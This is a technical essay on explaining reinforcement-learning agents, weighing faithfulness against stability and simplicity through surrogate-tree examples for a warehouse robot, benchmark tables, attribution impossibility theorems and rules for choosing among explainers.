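An explainer can score perfectly on stability and simplicity without using any information about the agent. The shortest possible explanation of the warehouse robot is "it always drives forward", which stays the same whatever state the robot is in, whichever steps someone samples and however often they rerun the method. But it is right in only 78% of steps at site A and 60% at site B, and a reader would never learn from it that the robot turns or docks. For attributions, Yeh and colleagues measure sensitivity, which is how far an explanation moves when the input changes slightly, and point out that an explainer that returns the same scores for every input has the lowest possible sensitivity.

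The criteria don't have to conflict. The robot's own three-line policy, for example, is short, stable and completely faithful. Whether the criteria conflict depends partly on the agent and partly on how evaluators measure each property.

### How much a small surrogate loses

The table compares four decision-tree surrogates for the robot, with size measured by number of leaves. The last column uses the stakes assumed earlier, where a docking state counts 50 times as much as any other state.

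| Surrogate | Leaves | Agreement, site A | Agreement, site B | Weighted by stakes, site A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always drives forward | 1 | 78% | 60% | 39% |
| Never docks | 2 | 98% | 80% | 49% |
| Ignores parcels | 3 | 98% | 80% | 99% |
| Exact policy | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third leaf does not raise plain agreement, because it replaces mistakes about docking with equally common mistakes about parcels. No other three-leaf tree does better. An engineer who stopped adding leaves once plain agreement stopped rising would therefore keep the two-leaf tree, which never predicts docking. When agreement is weighted by the stakes, the third leaf raises it by 50 points.

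For real agents, *ReShap* compares three types of surrogate. Linear regression is the smallest, with one weight per feature and a constant, and it rounds its single output to the nearest action number. Logistic regression has a separate set of weights for each action. The figures below show each surrogate's return as a percentage of the agent's. PPO, DQN and A2C are the algorithms used to train the agents.

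| Agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1471.0% |

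The smallest surrogate performs worst, but probably not mainly because of its size. Action numbers are only labels, so if a surrogate outputs 6 when the candidates are actions 2 and 10, its output is unrelated to either. The comparison is between types of surrogate, so it doesn't show how many leaves a tree needs to avoid losing return.

In the last row, the tree agrees with the agent in 78.0% of states and logistic regression in 73.0%, yet the tree earns less than half the agent's return and logistic regression earns almost double the agent's return. *ReShap* concludes that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That ranking makes sense for someone who wants a simpler controller to replace the agent, but it seems backwards for an explanation, because a reader who studied the logistic surrogate would expect the agent to perform much better than it does.

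Some very small surrogates achieve nearly the same return as the agent. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) fits linear policies using an objective with two parts. The first trains the surrogate to match the agent's action probabilities, and the second rewards it for choosing actions that the agent estimates to have high value. The second part focuses the surrogate's limited capacity on decisions where a mistake would greatly reduce the return. On a pole-balancing task with 100 possible actions, imitation alone came close to the agent's return, and adding the second part raised the average return and made it less variable. On a task in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley, imitation alone was enough because small errors do little harm there.

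Their third agent traded a financial asset using many features of the order book. Most of those features had high standard importance scores, but the linear surrogate reduced to one rule: to buy if traders want to buy more at the best price than others are offering to sell, and to short-sell if they want to buy less. The rule was profitable in a setting without transaction costs.

These results show that a simple policy can do the agent's job, but not that it makes the same choices, because Dispoto and colleagues report returns and profits rather than agreement. In their pole-balancing task, the action number sets the force through a sine wave that runs through two full cycles, so about four different numbers produce nearly the same push. A surrogate could therefore choose a different number from the agent at almost every step and still move the cart in almost the same way.

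### Paying for stability

A faithful explanation has to change when the agent's behaviour does, so a demand for stability under altered inputs can conflict with faithfulness directly. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, treat this as an optimisation problem. They look for the attribution scores that minimise a weighted sum of losses:

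$$E^{*} = \arg\min_{E}\ \sum_i \lambda_i\, L_i(E; f)$$

Here *f* is the function to explain, such as the probability of an action, and *E* gives a list of scores for each input. Each loss measures how badly *E* does on one property, and the user sets the weights λ. For a fixed set of inputs, the losses for faithfulness and stability are

$$L_{\text{faithful}} = \sum_n \lVert w_n - \nabla f(x_n)\rVert^2 \qquad L_{\text{stable}} = \sum_{n,m} S_{nm}\,\lVert w_n - w_m\rVert^2$$

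where *w*<sub>n</sub> is the list of scores for input *x*<sub>n</sub>, ∇*f*(*x*<sub>n</sub>) is the gradient there, and *S*<sub>nm</sub> is how similar inputs *n* and *m* are. Two further losses penalise large scores (complexity) and different scores for related features, such as neighbouring pixels (smoothness).

The function *x*² has slopes of 0 and 10 at the inputs 0 and 5. If the user sets the similarity of the two inputs to 1 and puts all the weight on faithfulness, the best scores are 0 and 10. With all the weight on stability, any two equal scores are optimal, which is the constant explanation again. With equal weights, the best scores are 4 and 6.

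Tadesse and colleagues state that all four properties can be optimal at once only if the function is linear. Under their definitions, however, linearity isn't enough, because the complexity loss is lowest when every score is zero, and all-zero scores are faithful only to a constant function.

They tested their method on polynomials, waves and exponentials of three features. For most of these functions, it was the only method that covered the whole range of best compromises between faithfulness and stability. A rival method that blends existing explanations was limited by the explanations it had to blend, and another that uses a genetic algorithm gave no control over which compromise it found. This result is not surprising, since their method directly minimises the losses used to compare the methods.

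When SmoothGrad was applied to a sum of cubes, averaging over a wider spread of noisy copies reduced faithfulness and left stability unchanged. Users often expect a wider spread to make explanations more stable and less faithful, and Tadesse and colleagues cite Tan and Tian (2023) for evidence that the balance depends on this setting. In the sum of cubes, each term *x*³ has slope 3*x*², and averaging that slope over noise with variance δ² gives 3*x*² + 3δ². Every score rises by the same amount, which moves it further from the true slope but leaves the differences between explanations unchanged. For the exponential function, averaging multiplies every score by the same number greater than 1, which makes the explanations both less faithful and less stable.

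The main experiments also exaggerate the conflict. They set the similarity to 1 for every pair of inputs on a grid from −5 to 5, so they penalize an explanation for differing even between opposite corners of the grid. Few people would want that kind of stability. For example, an explainer that evened out the robot's two reasons for driving forward would be wrong about both.

### When smoothing improves both

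Yeh and colleagues found cases where explanations could be made more stable without becoming less faithful. On images of handwritten digits, smoothing a plain gradient explanation cut its sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Across three attribution methods and three image datasets, smoothing never increased either measure.

They also proved when to expect this. The smoothed explanation's infidelity is at most

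$$\frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

times the average infidelity of the original explanations nearby, so smoothing generally helps when this fraction is below 1. *C*<sub>1</sub> compares how much the model's own responses vary between nearby inputs with how wrong the original explanations are there. It is small when the model is much steadier than its explanations. *C*<sub>2</sub> measures how far the errors of nearby explanations cancel out. If half the errors are +1 and half are −1, it is 0, and if all of them are +1, it is 1 and averaging gains nothing. The paper allows *C*<sub>1</sub> up to 1/√2, but the denominator is positive only when *C*<sub>1</sub> is below 1/4, so the guarantee needs the stricter limit.

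Smoothing helps when the explanations are noisy and the model isn't. It would make the explanation of the robot's docking decision worse, because an average over the neighbouring states would mix in explanations of turning and driving forward.

Even in Yeh and colleagues' own results, the most faithful explanation was not always the most stable. On photographs, an explanation built to minimise infidelity had the lowest infidelity (0.04) but also the highest sensitivity (1.33), making it the least stable. Removing noise can improve both faithfulness and stability, but once the noise is gone, someone still has to choose between them.

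### Is stability a precondition of faithfulness?

Pinto and Paquette call stability a prerequisite for faithfulness because an explanation that isn't adequately stable is unlikely to match the model's internal state. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, go further, arguing that robust, reproducible explanations should lead to faithful ones. Yeh and colleagues show that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby. But they also accept that some sensitivity comes from the model itself, and that removing it could push the explanation towards a constant, which would be useless.

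Much of this disagreement disappears once one asks what has changed between the two explanations. If only the explainer's random numbers differ, there is one correct score φ, and the estimate's average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\phi-\phi)^2\bigr] = \operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi) + \bigl(\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi]-\phi\bigr)^2$$

An explanation's error consists of the variation between reruns and the error that averaging more runs cannot remove. Variation between reruns sets a minimum on the error, so stability across reruns is a precondition for faithfulness. It isn't sufficient, because an explainer can give the same wrong score on every run. Stability under changes to the state or the agent is different, because a faithful explanation may then have to change too.

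An explanation can be reproducible and still be wrong, as an example from Lee and colleagues shows. A translation model uses the masculine form when it translates "the doctor" into Spanish. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron is active for all of them. The explanations "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" will both pass every repeated test on such examples. Only sentences that break this pattern can distinguish them, and only the first explanation would mean that the model infers sex from profession.

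Written explanations are a partial exception, because two different ones can both be true of the same step and merely incomplete.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Several researchers have proved that attributions can't have certain combinations of properties. The theorems rest on quite different assumptions, and they don't show that every explanation of a fixed agent must be unstable or unfaithful.

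In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over the background data. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get alone. They prove that a user who has only these scores may predict the model's behavior near the input no better than by guessing, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output.

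Suppose two agents' probability of braking depends only on their speed, and is 0 at a standstill and 0.6 at 50 km/h. The first agent's probability keeps rising with speed, while the second's peaks at 40 km/h and then falls. With a standstill as the background, completeness requires speed to get a score of 0.6 at 50 km/h for both agents. A reader who took the positive score to mean that going slightly faster makes braking more likely would be right about the first agent but wrong about the second.

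The theorem assumes that the possible models include a rich set of functions made of straight-line pieces, as ordinary neural networks do. It also assumes that each feature can take many values and that some of the background data lie outside the neighbourhood being explained. The theorem therefore does not cover the warehouse robot, whose features are yes-or-no facts. The result concerns the worst case over models, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets. They recommend deciding on the question first and then querying the model repeatedly. For the braking agent, that means raising the speed a little and running the policy again.

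Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. By the paper's own definitions, a ranking is stable if it survives retraining and complete if it orders every pair of features. The theorem assumes that retraining can produce two models that rank a pair of correlated features in opposite orders. A faithful ranking must match each model's order, a stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete ranking must put one of the two features first, so no ranking can meet all three requirements. The proof has been checked in the proof assistant Lean.

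Such features are common. In a survey of 77 public datasets, retraining changed the feature rankings in 68% of them. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where two features can't be separated.

Whether averaging explanations across training runs is a good solution depends on what the reader wants to explain. A robot might have two battery gauges that always agree. One training run could produce a policy that reads the first gauge, and another run a policy that reads the second. The averaged explanation gives the gauges equal importance, which is accurate for the training method but false for either policy. An engineer deciding which gauge to repair needs an explanation of the policy this robot is running, and can give up stability under retraining to get it. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP computes the right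 values for each model.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions if a single group of features is correlated, and it proposes scoring groups of features instead. The two battery gauges would then share one score, which is accurate for a reader who only needs to know that the battery mattered.

### Plausible explanations of the wrong model

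An explanation can also become more convincing without becoming more faithful. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, studied this in image classifiers. Some developers penalize a classifier during training if its explanation highlights anything other than the object a person has marked. They hope that a classifier with the right explanation will also use the right evidence.

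To test this, they placed pictures of clothing on unrelated backgrounds and added shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner whose colour usually indicated the answer. They knew where the clothing was in each picture, so they measured plausibility as the share of the explanation's highlighting that fell on it. They measured fidelity by altering features in order of their scores and checking whether the highest-scoring ones affected the output soonest and most.

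Penalising the explanations raised plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy without the helpful shortcut rose by at most 1.6 points. Training the classifier on pictures of the clothing alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, mostly when the shortcut was easy to separate from the clothing. Neither improvement reliably brought higher fidelity.

Explanations can look more plausible to people while becoming less faithful to the classifier. In one case, Dembinsky and colleagues combined all their training methods on data with a coloured square that matched the answer 95% of the time. The classifier relied more on the clothing and the explanations moved towards it too, but fidelity fell. They think the explanations moved further than the classifier did. Without these methods, the explanations had pointed at the square, which looked wrong to a person but accurately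 showed what the classifier used.

Plausibility and fidelity did not always move in opposite directions. For one of the two network types, the penalties also improved the fidelity of some gradient-based explanations. So the experiment shows that one property can't stand in for the other, but not that more of one means less of the other. Yeh and colleagues even found that faithfulness helped readers. Sixteen people had to work out whether a classifier relied on a picture or its caption. They were right 88% of the time with the explanation that had the lowest infidelity, and between 47% and 53% of the time with three others. But that explanation came from changes that covered exactly one half of the image, either the picture or the caption, so it was built to answer the same question the participants were asked.

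A post-hoc explainer doesn't modify the agent, so choosing a plausible one can't change the agent as these penalties changed the classifiers. The result is more relevant to developers who train an agent to give reasons that people like. Dembinsky and colleagues extend the same caution to language models. Kim and colleagues' Crafter experiment, in which the accounts were fluent but mostly wrong, provides evidence from an actual agent.

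### A direct comparison on trained agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from classifiers and artificial functions. The mathematics also applies to a single step of an agent's run, because the probability of an action is a function of the state. It doesn't cover whole runs or returns, and the measured effects may differ in size for agents. Agents that pick from a list of actions can switch actions abruptly between neighbouring states, and smoothing is least likely to help there.

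Xiong and colleagues' XRL-Bench compares explainers on trained agents. One agent plays a commercial basketball game with 520 features and 52 actions, three play small games with 4 to 12 features, and two play Atari games from the screen. Besides PGI, PGU and Relative Input Stability, the benchmark has two masking tests, which set features to zero and record how often the agent still takes the same action. That rate should be low when the important features are masked and high when the unimportant ones are.

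The table ranks the seven explainers in two of the games, with 1 as the best rank. Each cell gives the rank in the basketball game first and the rank in Cart Pole second.

| Explainer | Important features masked | Unimportant features masked | PGI | PGU | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 4 / 6 | 2 / 5 | 1 / 4 |
| TabularLIME | 2 / 7 | 2 / 6 | 1 / 4 | 1 / 4 | 7 / 5 |
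| DeepSHAP | 5 / 4 | 7 / 4 | 6 / 3 | 7 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| GradientSHAP | 4 / 3 | 5 / 3 | 7 / 1 | 6 / 2 | 5 / 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 / 2 | 6 / 2 | 5 / 2 | 5 / 1 | 6 / 1 |
| SARFA | 6 / 6 | 3 / 7 | 2 / 5 | 3 / 6 | 2 / 6 |
| Perturbation Saliency | 7 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 3 / 7 | 4 / 6 | 4 / 7 |

The ranking of methods depends on the measure and the game. In the basketball game, TabularLIME, a version of LIME for tables of features, is best on both prediction gaps but worst on stability. In Cart Pole, Integrated Gradients is first or second on every measure, so faithfulness and stability largely go together there. TabularSHAP ranks first on both masking tests in Cart Pole but sixth of seven on PGI, although all three are meant to measure faithfulness. Measures of faithfulness disagree with each other at least as much as faithfulness conflicts with stability.

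The most worrying results are from Flappy Bird. Masking the supposedly important features should change the agent's action more often than masking the unimportant ones, but for six of the seven explainers it changed the action less often. The only exception was TabularSHAP, Xiong and colleagues' own method.

The scoring also slightly favours explainers that produce negative scores. A large negative score could mean that a feature is important or that it belongs at the bottom of the list, so Xiong and colleagues computed results both ways and kept the better one. SARFA and Perturbation Saliency produce only positive scores, so each had only one result.

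None of the five measures covers readability or operating context, yet both mattered in the paper's practical example. An agent in a fighting game kept attacking twice before using a special skill, whereas expert players attack once. The explanation of the second attack showed that the main reason for not using the skill was that the game had marked it as unavailable. Engineers traced this to a programming bug and fixed it, and the agent then learned the expert move. They could use the explanation because they understood its top feature and because that feature described which actions were available to the agent.

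Kim and colleagues' newer CRAFTER-XAI-Bench tests written explanations, so it complements XRL-Bench but can't settle which attribution method to use.

### Ways to choose

The simplest way to combine criteria is a weighted score. Suppose an engineer at site A averages agreement, stability and simplicity. Stability is the chance that a second fit to fresh data gives the same rules, and simplicity starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 for every leaf after the first. The last surrogate in the table comes from a learner that fits a tree with up to four leaves to 200 independent states.

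| Surrogate | Agreement | Stability | Simplicity | Average | Docking steps right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always drives forward | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0% |
| Never docks | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0% |
| Up to four leaves | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 98% |

The tree that never docks scores highest, and even the constant explanation scores higher than the only surrogate that describes the robot properly. Changing the weights does not help much. If stability and simplicity share the remaining weight equally, agreement needs more than about 85% of the total before that surrogate ranks first. The underlying problem is that a weighted score lets a good result on one criterion make up for a failure on another.

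Averaging an explainer's ranks across criteria can hide a weakness. In XRL-Bench's basketball game, TabularLIME has the second-best average rank, although it is the least stable of the seven explainers. Averaging the raw values would be worse. In Cart Pole, stability values range from about 14 to 55 while masking test scores range from 0 to 1, so the average would depend almost entirely on stability.

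Tadesse and colleagues also use a weighted sum, but they let users change the weights and see the resulting compromises instead of treating one score as final. They cite user studies in which people audited models better with faithful explanations and answered what-if questions better with stable ones, so different users have good reason to choose different weights.

A second approach, the Pareto rule, removes an explainer only if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The rule needs no weights, and it can separate explainers that tie on average rank, as DeepSHAP and TabularSHAP do in Cart Pole. There, Integrated Gradients beats DeepSHAP on all five measures, while no explainer beats TabularSHAP on the masking tests. Across the four games with tables of features, the rule removes Perturbation Saliency every time, and TabularSHAP is the only explainer it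 keeps in all four.

The Pareto rule can't remove the constant explanation, because no other explanation is simpler or more stable. The rule also tends to keep more explainers as the number of criteria grows, and tiny differences can decide which ones it keeps. In Cart Pole, the rule keeps GradientSHAP only because its PGI is 0.655, compared with 0.654 for Integrated Gradients.

The third approach sets a minimum on each criterion. Pinto and Paquette support a version of this, arguing that a useful explanation must be both faithful and intelligible "past a minimum threshold". Only this approach can reject the constant explanation outright, provided that the minimum applies to the right measure of agreement. At site A, the tree that never docks would pass a minimum of 95% overall agreement but fail a minimum of 90% for each action.

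The rules work best in sequence. An engineer can first set minimums, including one for rare actions with high stakes, then drop any explainer that another beats on every criterion, and finally choose among the rest according to the reader's purpose. Sometimes no explainer will meet the minimums. With 50 states instead of 200, the four-leaf learner finds the docking rule in only 64% of samples, so no surrogate in the table would reach the minimum for docking, and the engineer would have to collect more data before choosing one.
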